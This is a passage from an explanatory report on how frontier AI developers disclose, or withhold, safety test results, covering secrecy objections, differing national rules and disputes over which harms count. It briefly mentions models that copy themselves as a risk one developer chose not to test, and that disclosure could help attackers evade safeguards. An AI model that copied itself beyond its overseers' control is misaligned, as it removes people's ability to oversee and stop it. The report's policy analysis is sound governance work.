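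The companies have a point about pausing, since a developer that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. The argument is much weaker for disclosure, because a developer that has finished its tests loses little time by publishing the failure rates. Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest developers, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle of their index, and suggest that big companies want to avoid a humiliating score but gain little from an excellent one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask more questions before they buy. If so, deployers have more influence over disclosure than they realise.

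### Secrecy

Developers also have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines objections to disclosing details of models that companies use internally. Disclosure could reveal research plans to competitors, prompt rivals to speed up, help attackers evade safeguards or damage the company's reputation. Running the necessary tests regularly also takes work.

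The researchers answer most of these objections by varying who sees what. The public could get summaries, perhaps after a short delay, while regulators and trusted outside testers get the details in confidence. Developers could report benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They concede that nothing fully removes the risk to a company's reputation, because a regulator may be alarmed by what it learns. But that is a poor reason for secrecy, since regulators most need to know about the practices that would alarm them.

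OpenAI gave a different reason, telling the institute that some findings are unpublished because certain outside testers, including government institutes, prefer not to release their full results. Withholding results is reasonable when they contain instructions that could help someone make a weapon, but not when they show how often a model encourages disordered eating, because that figure is of no use to an attacker.

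### Different national rules

The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers severe risks from the most advanced models or sets out how to assess them. Chinese developers must instead prepare for the regulator's tests of 31 content risks. A developer could pass all of these tests and still get an F for risk assessment in the index. This probably explains part of the silence from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, but it can't explain Mistral's, because Mistral is based in the EU.

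American states and foreign governments also disagree about which companies and models their rules should cover. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that such details can look minor but have often blocked legislation. Until governments agree, a developer can comply with one country's laws while ignoring a norm that another country requires.

### Disagreement about which harms matter

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report with co-leaders from China and the University of Cambridge, identifies crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers. It describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as poorly understood, but still recommends dangerous-capability evaluations and red-teaming before deployment, with limits set in advance, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.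 Staff from Alibaba Cloud contributed to the report, though it doesn't represent the company's position. By June, the company had published no dangerous-capability evaluations for its flagship model.

Some of the experts who graded the nine companies had the opposite complaint about Western developers. One called the developers' definition of dangerous capabilities "overly narrow" and disconnected from harms that have already happened, including deaths. The definition is probably too narrow for the homework company too, since its main risk lies in ordinary conversations.

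These disagreements can justify different choices of tests, but not a failure to report those choices. Cohere, a Canadian developer whose framework scored lowest of the twelve, left out radiological and nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves because it considered the research on those risks immature. Critics may disagree, but they know what Cohere didn't test and why, and a deployer worried about those risks can choose another model.
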